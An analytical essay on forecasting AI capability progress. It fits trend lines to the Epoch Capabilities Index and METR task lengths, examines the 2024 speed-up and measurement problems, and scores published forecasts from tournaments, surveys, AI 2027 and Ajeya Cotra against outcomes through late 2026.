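Two models may have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues compare them indirectly, through other models and benchmarks that overlap with both. They assume that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a steeper slope means scores rise faster around that point. Ho and colleagues estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also set its slope to 1, which fixes the size of a unit.

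Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, should score 33%. If the best models then gain 0.55 units a year, the top score should be 60% after one year, 82% after two and 93% after three. When capability grows steadily, scores on any single benchmark therefore rise slowly at first, then rapidly, and then level off.

The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so it doesn't assume that capability rises linearly over time. Capability still rose linearly among models that set a record on release, at 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's progress is about the difference between GPT-4.5, at 2.09 units, and GPT-5.

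In October 2025, Ho and colleagues extended this line by three years, over which it rises 1.65 units to about 4.4 in October 2028. The published ECI uses a different scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 points, and a score of 4.4 corresponds to about 192 on the ECI.

The first year of that projection is now over. The line implies 3.3 units in October 2026, or roughly 165 points. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the leading model a score of 166, so the forecast of the broad index was off by about one point, or one month of progress. The same line would have been less accurate for the two narrower indices Lee reports. It would have been about 5 points too low on mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra holds the record with 170, and 2 points too low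 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead of it with 167. The forecast horizon is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from breadth, though one year and two subjects are a small sample.

The three-year figure is less precise than it looks. Ho and colleagues convert capability into METR task length with a formula fitted to models that have both scores:

task length in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

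The forecast task length for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval for the yearly rate spans only 0.66 units after three years, but the formula converts that into an elevenfold range of task lengths. The same forecast can therefore look less precise as a task length than it does on the ECI.

The line also doesn't account for the causes of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year (range roughly 0.1 to 0.5). At that rate, capability would reach about 3.65 in October 2028 instead of 4.4.

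### How METR task length is fitted

METR's researchers estimate task length separately for each model. According to METR (2026), the task set has about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% task length, and β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families get less weight, so twenty similar tasks don't dominate the result. Setting the probability to 80% gives a task length of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% task length is about 1.2 hours. If β is 1, it is 3 hours.

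The trend comes from a second fit, a straight line through the logarithm of h against release date. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, h doubled about every seven months. METR found that this exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one. It also considered a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, but saw no sign of growth slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, small changes in the early points can greatly change the estimated ceiling. The past trend is therefore almost no help in predicting where growth will stop, which matters far more for a forecast ten years ahead than for next year's.

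The AI Futures Project, the group behind a scenario called *AI 2027*, extended the trend soon after METR published it. At the long-run rate, models would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. At the faster rate seen in 2024 and early 2025, they would reach them in 2027. The dates differ only because the trend line was fitted to different years.

### Was the speed-up in 2024 real?

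Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the trend by fitting two straight lines that meet at the best-fitting date, which was April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. They counted a change as an acceleration only if the growth rate doubled, so this increase fell just short.

The rule is not very reliable. In simulations where progress doubled in speed, it usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% with the least favourable noise levels and periods. An alarm is therefore a reason to look for other evidence.

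Epoch AI also finds that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR task length by 40% in October 2024. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the ECI rose 8.2 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. Epoch AI's September 2026 fit, which separates reasoning models from earlier ones, gives rates of 6 and 14 points a year. The estimated break is large in both fits, but its exact size depends on how the models are divided.

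The two measures do not independently confirm each other, because both rely on many of the same models and largely on tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR's task-length measure may also be distorted. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian re-examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were almost no harder for the AI systems than shorter ones. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's measured task length from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, required a much larger improvement.

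Part of METR's 2024 speed-up may be an artefact of this flat stretch. Leading models were leaving it by early 2025, when the AI Futures Project put their time horizons between 15 minutes and an hour, depending on the success rate required. But the flat stretch can't explain the later growth, because GPT-5 was already above two hours in August 2025, and tasks in that range get steadily harder as they get longer. The flat stretch also doesn't affect the ECI, which doesn't use task times.

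Even if the speed-up was real, it might not last. METR's original explanation, which the AI Futures Project quotes, was that developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in a row. METR thought this would probably raise the growth rate, but said it might be a one-time gain from easy improvements. Some observers expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of training compute and could no longer expand faster than everything else.

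### Three forecasts for the end of 2026

These three views lead to different forecasts. Under the first, the speed-up was a temporary deviation, and capability returns to the old trend line. Under the second, the gains are permanent but growth slows to its old rate. Under the third, the faster rate continues.

For the ECI, the old line can start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024, and rise 8.2 points a year. The other two forecasts start from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154 in November 2025, and rise 8.2 and 15.5 points a year. For METR task length, the old line reaches 167 hours in 2030, and the other two forecasts start from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. In the month GPT-5 was released, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that task length was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically.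 Both rates were therefore available to forecasters at the time.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | ECI | METR task length, 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old line | 151 | 1.5 to 5 hours |
| Old rate from the new level | 163 | 12 hours |
| Faster rate continues | 171 | 31 hours |
| Latest result | 166 | about 40 hours |

METR's update of 20 November 2026 gives the latest task length. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the working week is the 50% figure METR usually quotes, extrapolating at the faster rate underestimated task length by a factor of 1.3, and extrapolating at the old rate underestimated it by a factor of 3.3. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February 2026, ten months earlier than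 expected at the old rate.

The faster rate also did better on the ECI. In June 2026, the record was 162, while the faster rate implied 163 and the old rate implied 159. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is already above the old rate's forecast for the end of the year.

A return to the old trend line was never plausible for the record ECI score, because a record can't fall back to normal the way share valuations can. The score would have had to stay at 154 until the old line reached that level in mid-2027.

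The most recent data did not always give the best forecast. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) estimated that task length had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives about 120 hours at the end of 2026, three times the reported figure. A trend fitted to a short window adapts quickly to a trend break, but a few unusually strong models can distort it.

A year was also too short for the choice of trend to matter much on the ECI. The second and third forecasts differ by 8 points, less than the 10-point width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for January 2027. Averaging them would have produced an error of only a few points. After five years, forecasts based on the same two rates would be 36 points apart, and their average would be off by about 18 points if either turned out to be right.

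### Errors before and after the break

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to models released before September 2024 and compared it with progress over the next year, which it slightly underestimated. They deliberately chose the worst cutoff for the forecast, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model.

Later scores make it possible to follow the error for longer. Suppose a forecaster in June 2024 started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assumed 8.2 points a year:

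| Record | Forecast horizon | Forecast | Actual | Absolute error | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 14 months | 139 | 150 | 11 points | 1.3 years |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 17 months | 142 | 154 | 12 points | 1.5 years |
| Record in June 2026 | 24 months | 146 | 162 | 16 points | 1.9 years |

The error grew almost in step with the forecast gain. After 14 months the forecaster expected a gain of 9 points and was wrong by 11, and after 24 months both figures were 16. Surprises did not cancel out over the longer period because the main error was in the drift. A forecaster who started from GPT-5 and assumed 15.5 points a year would have been within about a point in both November 2025 and June 2026, but this is a favorable test because the 15.5 estimate already used some of the same results.

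One break also provides a rough check on how stable the drift is. Epoch AI's interval for January 2027 suggests yearly noise of about 3 points. For a ten-year forecast to have a better signal-to-noise ratio than a one-year forecast, yearly changes in the drift would have to stay below 0.55 times that noise, or about 1.6 points. If the drift were that stable, growth rates over two successive two-year periods would usually differ by less than 4 points. They actually differed by about 7, which should happen by chance about once in 25 times. The true probability is somewhat higher, because researchers chose the dividing date to make the contrast as large as possible. But on this evidence AI's drift looks less stable than that of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, and the horizon with the best ratio may be closer to two years than to ten.

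A second break may already be under way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR (2026) explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

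The public ECI record shows no such doubling. The index rose by 8 points in the seven months after Gemini 3 Pro. At twice the earlier rate, it would have risen by about 18. Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead, but the company's internal scores can't confirm or rule this out. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, notes on Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an index built mostly from internal benchmarks, whose scores are not directly comparable with public ones. If the public index began rising twice as fast at the start of 2027, at 28 points a year instead of 14, a straight-line forecast would be 14 points too low after one year and 140 after ten.

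### What a change of tasks does to the trend

A long extrapolation assumes that a unit of the measure means the same thing throughout. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked this for seven AI systems that METR had measured with both its original tasks and its revised ones, known as Time Horizon 1.1. If the revision had only changed every task length by the same percentage, one doubling on the old scale would equal one doubling on the new scale. Costa found instead that each old doubling was worth 1.206 new ones (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390).

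METR's own estimates changed by a similar amount when it revised its tasks, although the models had not changed. With the original tasks, task length had doubled every 109 days since 2024, and with the revised tasks every 89 days, which is 1.22 times as fast. The difference between the two rates multiplies the forecast by 1.7 over one year, by nearly five over three years, and by about 180 over ten years.

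Seven systems are too few to measure the effect well. Costa calculates that researchers would need to test about 31 systems on both versions to have a good chance of detecting a 10% change in the scale. The interval also includes a change of only 2%, which would hardly matter for a three-year forecast.

Changing the analysis but not the tasks affects the trend much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

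Overstating every task length by the same factor does less harm to a long extrapolation than getting the doubling time wrong. If every task length is too high by a factor of 2.3, a line that doubles every 3.6 months gives dates about four months early, whether the date is next year or ten years away. If the doubling time is wrong, the date error grows the further ahead the line is extended. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias in the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true trend would be steeper or shallower depending on how the mix of people changed with task length.

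### Too few long tasks

METR's March 2026 task set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, where new measurements are needed. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals often extend from half the central estimate to double it.

With few long tasks, results on shorter tasks can affect task-length estimates in unexpected ways. METR changed the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% task length from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% earlier. The 80% task length almost doubled, to more than two hours.

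Other reasonable analysis choices also matter most for the newest models. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's result by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of research-engineering tasks. For most models the change was 5–10%. Fitting alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% task lengths by up to 35% and raised 80% task lengths by up to 100%.

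The lengths assigned to long tasks are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by skilled people are within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, researchers estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest probably got that rating partly because their lengths were overestimated, which inflates results for the best models. METR's tentative correction lowers those results by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, and counting the failed ones raises task lengths by 28–47%.

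Developers may also train their models on tasks like those in the benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, many of them cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems that companies already train for. Succeeding at one or two more of the 14 could noticeably raise a model's result, even if its other abilities had not changed.

The ECI also has a shortage of hard benchmarks. Most benchmarks in Anthropic's version are below Claude Mythos Preview's level, which makes the model's score less certain. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

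METR's November 2026 update addresses part of the problem by adding much longer tasks. It also changes the measure again, so some of the difference between the new results and the old trend line may come from the tasks, as it did in January. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the rest of the title, they add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

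### Dependence on one source and missing compute data

METR's results also make up most of the public evidence. Costa collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress up to August 2026, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's programme. The sample is selected, not exhaustive, but it draws on sources forecasters commonly use. Costa calculates that, given the unequal shares, the sample contains as much variety as 1.85 equally represented sources. If METR's tasks share a flaw, it will affect all 52 results, and fitting a line to more of them will not correct it.

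Costa's other main finding, about the causes of the trend, is that few AI systems have the data needed to relate task length to compute. Someone who expects growth in compute to slow would want to relate the two, as Lafond and colleagues related solar prices to production. Only seven of the 62 AI systems in the audit have both a compute estimate and a METR result. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, have compute estimates but no METR result. Of the 27 closed models, 19 have no public compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

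Compute figures are increasingly unavailable for the newest models. Forecasters can still extrapolate the capability trend over time, but without those figures they have no good way to test whether the speed-up came from more computing power or better methods.

### Whether the tasks represent real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, so even an accurate forecast of METR task length may not predict well what AI can do in a job. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the length of task AI can complete differs between them.

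Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths derived from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google published for their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the derived lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If task length on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's does, these gaps would mean a delay of about a year and a half. However, Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, so the delay may be getting longer. Four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, and the companies choose which work to count.

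The new METR tasks point to one reason for the gap. Some require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so the training that probably caused the 2024 speed-up may have improved performance less on tasks that require judgement. If so, an aggregate trend built from checkable tasks would reliably predict progress only on other checkable tasks, however short or long the forecast.

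## Forecasts one to three years ahead, scored

People can use information that a fitted line leaves out, such as which benchmarks developers are trying hardest to beat. Since 2022, several groups have collected people's forecasts of AI progress one to three years ahead, and enough of these forecasts have resolved to be scored. Most of them concern a single benchmark or event, so they provide more evidence about specific forecasts than about broad ones.

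### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the answers to those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

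Three of the resolved questions were about the best AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcomes:

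| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat a forecast of "no change" or a simple extrapolation of the trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than "no change", but no better than extrapolation.

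Superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 32 times the true amount. Experts were even more optimistic on both questions.

The low forecasts for MATH repeated an earlier mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH, and the actual score was at the far upper end of the range they thought possible.

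### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents, mostly recruited through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Their median benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where a score of 1 matches a strong human solution, they predicted 1.1 and the best result was 1.13. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, they predicted 60% and the best score was 72.6%.

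Some of these outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from running Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other new models might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The survey's organisers corrected the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error.

Forecasts of AI's effects were worse. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, barely more than the 0.45% in 2024, so a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate.

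About a third of respondents gave 80% intervals. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, compared with 58% for revenue. The benchmark figure is close to the ideal 80%, but it is limited evidence of good calibration because everyone forecast the same five scores. A surprising model release could have made most of the intervals for a benchmark miss at once.

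### The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes LEAP, a monthly survey of superforecasters, members of the public, and experts including computer scientists, economists and technologists. Many of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 proved too low well before then.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

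A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added just two more to that total. The median forecast was still too low, but with so few problems, a small change in ability can cause a large change in the score.

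The error on FrontierMath was larger. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The panel also forecast METR task length at 80% success. In April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute had told panellists that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already close to the experts' forecast, with more than seven months to go. Todd's forecast of 6 hours left more room for progress.

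Forecasts of revenue and use were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%.

In a review of the 18 months to October 2026, Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were usually too optimistic, though Todd considers their error small because things they expected within six months typically took six to 18. But 18 months instead of six is a large error for anyone planning six months ahead.

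### The grades of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress in 2025 was about 65% of what it had predicted for that year.

The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. It put the leading company's value at $500 billion in June 2025, which OpenAI reached by October. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the scenario's creators had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

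The overall grade depends on how the results are combined. Averaging the categories gives about 65%, while averaging the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. METR task length at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the creators' model, but 0.66 times as fast as on their original published graph, which contained an error.

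*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the pace to 70–90% in August 2026. Some of the improvement may come from no longer grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The largest error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened.

If progress stays at 75% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario places one year after publication will come four months late, and one it places two years after will come eight months late. The date error grows in proportion to the horizon, as it does for a trend line with the wrong drift.

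The assessment changed in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put that part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive forecast. This was a serious error in forecasting a broad quantity over a very short period. However, the outcome is an estimate based on METR's uncertain assessment of a single company, not a public score.

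### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. In January, Planned Obsolescence published her forecasts for the end of 2026. Her median forecasts for two aggregate measures were 169 for the ECI and 24 hours for METR task length at 50% success. With a few weeks of the year left, the latest results are 166 and about 40 hours. Her ECI forecast is slightly too high and her task-length forecast is too low, each by just under three months of progress at recent rates of growth.

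By the next month, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. If 40 hours is right, the new forecast was too high by a factor of at least 2.5, while her original forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7. The evidence for the change was imprecise, since METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

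### Broad and specific forecasts compared

The main results, arranged by breadth and then by horizon, are:

| Measure and forecaster | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Error in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggregate measures** | | | | |
| METR task length, 80% success (LEAP experts) | 8 months | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Probably too low |
| ECI (Cotra) | 1 year | 169 | 166 so far | Slightly too high |
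| METR task length, 50% success (Cotra) | 1 year | 24 hours | About 40 hours | Too low |
| Overall pace (AI 2027) | Up to 16 months | 100% | 65%, later 70–90% | Too high |
| **Single benchmarks** | | | | |
| RE-Bench (AI Digest) | 1 year | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| FrontierMath (AI Digest) | 1 year | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| SWE-bench Verified (AI Digest) | 1 year | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (AI Digest) | 1 year | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
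| Cybench (AI Digest) | 1 year | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (LEAP experts) | 1 year | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (2022 experts) | Up to 3 years | 30% chance on average | Happened | Too low |
| **Milestones** | | | | |
| Higher OpenAI rating for biological and similar risks (AI Digest) | 1 year | 30% chance | Happened | Too low |
| Olympiad gold (2022 experts) | 3 years | 8.6% chance | Happened | Too low |
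| **Economy and society** | | | | |
| AI companies' revenue (AI Digest) | 1 year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Public concern (AI Digest) | 1 year | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

One year ahead, broad forecasts varied less in accuracy than specific ones but were not clearly more accurate. Cotra's two forecasts of aggregate measures both have a skill of about 0.75 relative to a forecast of "no change", with task length measured in doublings. The five AI Digest benchmark forecasts have a median skill of 0.74 but range from 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified to 0.96 for FrontierMath. The comparison is rough because Cotra's forecasts are for a different year and come from one unusually successful forecaster.

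Four of the AI Digest benchmarks use percentages, which allows a fairer test with the same respondents and horizon. The median forecasts for the individual benchmarks missed by an average of 10.1 points. Combining the four into a simple index gives an average forecast of 62.5% and an average outcome of 69.1%, an error of 6.6 points. That is roughly the reduction expected from averaging four independent errors. Combining them helped because the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high while those for OSWorld and Cybench were too low.

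The table can't show how accuracy changes with the horizon, because the longer forecasts come from different people and concern different benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, compares horizons within one tournament. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved, and accuracy did not change with how long after closing a question resolved.

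This result doesn't show that errors stayed the same size. Prieto's score compares each forecast with one that spreads probability evenly over the range of possible answers, so a larger error could earn the same score if questions about the more distant future had wider ranges. The estimate is also imprecise. If Prieto measured the horizon in days, the 95% interval runs from a drop of about 0.73 in the score to a rise of about 0.73 for each extra year, and the average score was only 0.70.

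### Whether forecasters made the same mistakes

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated all four AI outcomes. If the four errors were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four outcomes happening at about one in 32,000. But a single unexpected improvement in language models could have caused all of them, in which case the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave to the least likely outcome. The tournament is therefore strong evidence that they underestimated AI progress in those years, but it does not provide four separate pieces of evidence.

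LEAP's forecasts were also mostly too low. Prieto found no bias across the Metaculus tournament as a whole, because errors in different subjects cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers.

The AI Digest median and *AI 2027* both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which was an exception among benchmarks. People who are optimistic about AI's abilities can still underestimate its commercial success. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but she underestimated revenue by nearly half.

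Political and social forecasts have also been too dramatic. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI assistants and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, neither of which happened on the scale he expected. Nardo argues that forecasters have no comparable trend to extrapolate for politics.

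### Why the forecasts were wrong

Some forecasters expected progress to return to its slower trend. In early 2025, Todd did not know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two rates. Cotra started from the long-run trend in task length, which implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised that estimate only to 24. LEAP's experts may have reasoned similarly. The growth they forecast, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December 2026, means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's rate for 2019 to early 2025. This reasoning can't explain the low forecasts of 2022, which were made before the speed-up.

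Todd also says he misread S-shaped benchmark curves. In the model behind the ECI, a steady increase in capability produces a steady increase in the log-odds of a correct answer, log(score/(1 − score)). A rise from 2% to 4% increases the log-odds by 0.71, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) and far more than a rise from 10% to 12% (0.21). A forecaster who expects equal percentage-point gains will therefore underestimate progress when scores are low.

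The curve can forecast FrontierMath scores well, but the result depends heavily on the starting date. The best score rose from 2% in early December 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, an increase of 3.5 in the log-odds. The same rate would have put the score at about 90% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 had already raised the score to 24% by late December 2024. From that starting point, the log-odds rose by only 0.8 in 2025, and the same method gives 55% for September 2026.

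Forecasts based on the curve can also be too high. Some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to reach about 90% because scores were already on the steep part of the curve. The best single model at the end of 2025 solved only 80.9% of the problems, though Epoch AI has found that 87% have been within reach of at least one model. The last problems were harder for any one model than these respondents expected.

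Outdated starting figures caused some of the largest errors at short horizons. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' combined annualised revenue, which relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the figure given. The same growth from the correct figure would have produced a forecast of about $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the error when measured as a ratio. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose nearly fivefold during the year.

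LEAP's task-length question had a similar problem. If experts had applied the same growth to the 3.1 hours that METR reported in May, they would have predicted about 7 hours instead of 3.4. Updating the starting level helps a one-year forecast much more than a ten-year forecast, where the growth rate matters most.

Forecasters can overreact to the latest result. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The survey's nearly perfect overall median therefore combines forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high.

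Respondents to the same survey also underestimated Cybench scores, partly because they thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny of their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They doubted that a model could help people without much training create a biological or similar threat, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 probably can.

### How the choice of questions and forecasters affects the results

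The two groups that forecast FrontierMath gave very different answers. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%. Most LEAP panellists, answering about eight months later with newer data, still predicted less than 32% for the end of 2026. AI Digest recruited people who already followed AI closely, while LEAP chose its panel to represent a wider range of experts. Forecasters' accuracy therefore depends heavily on who takes part.

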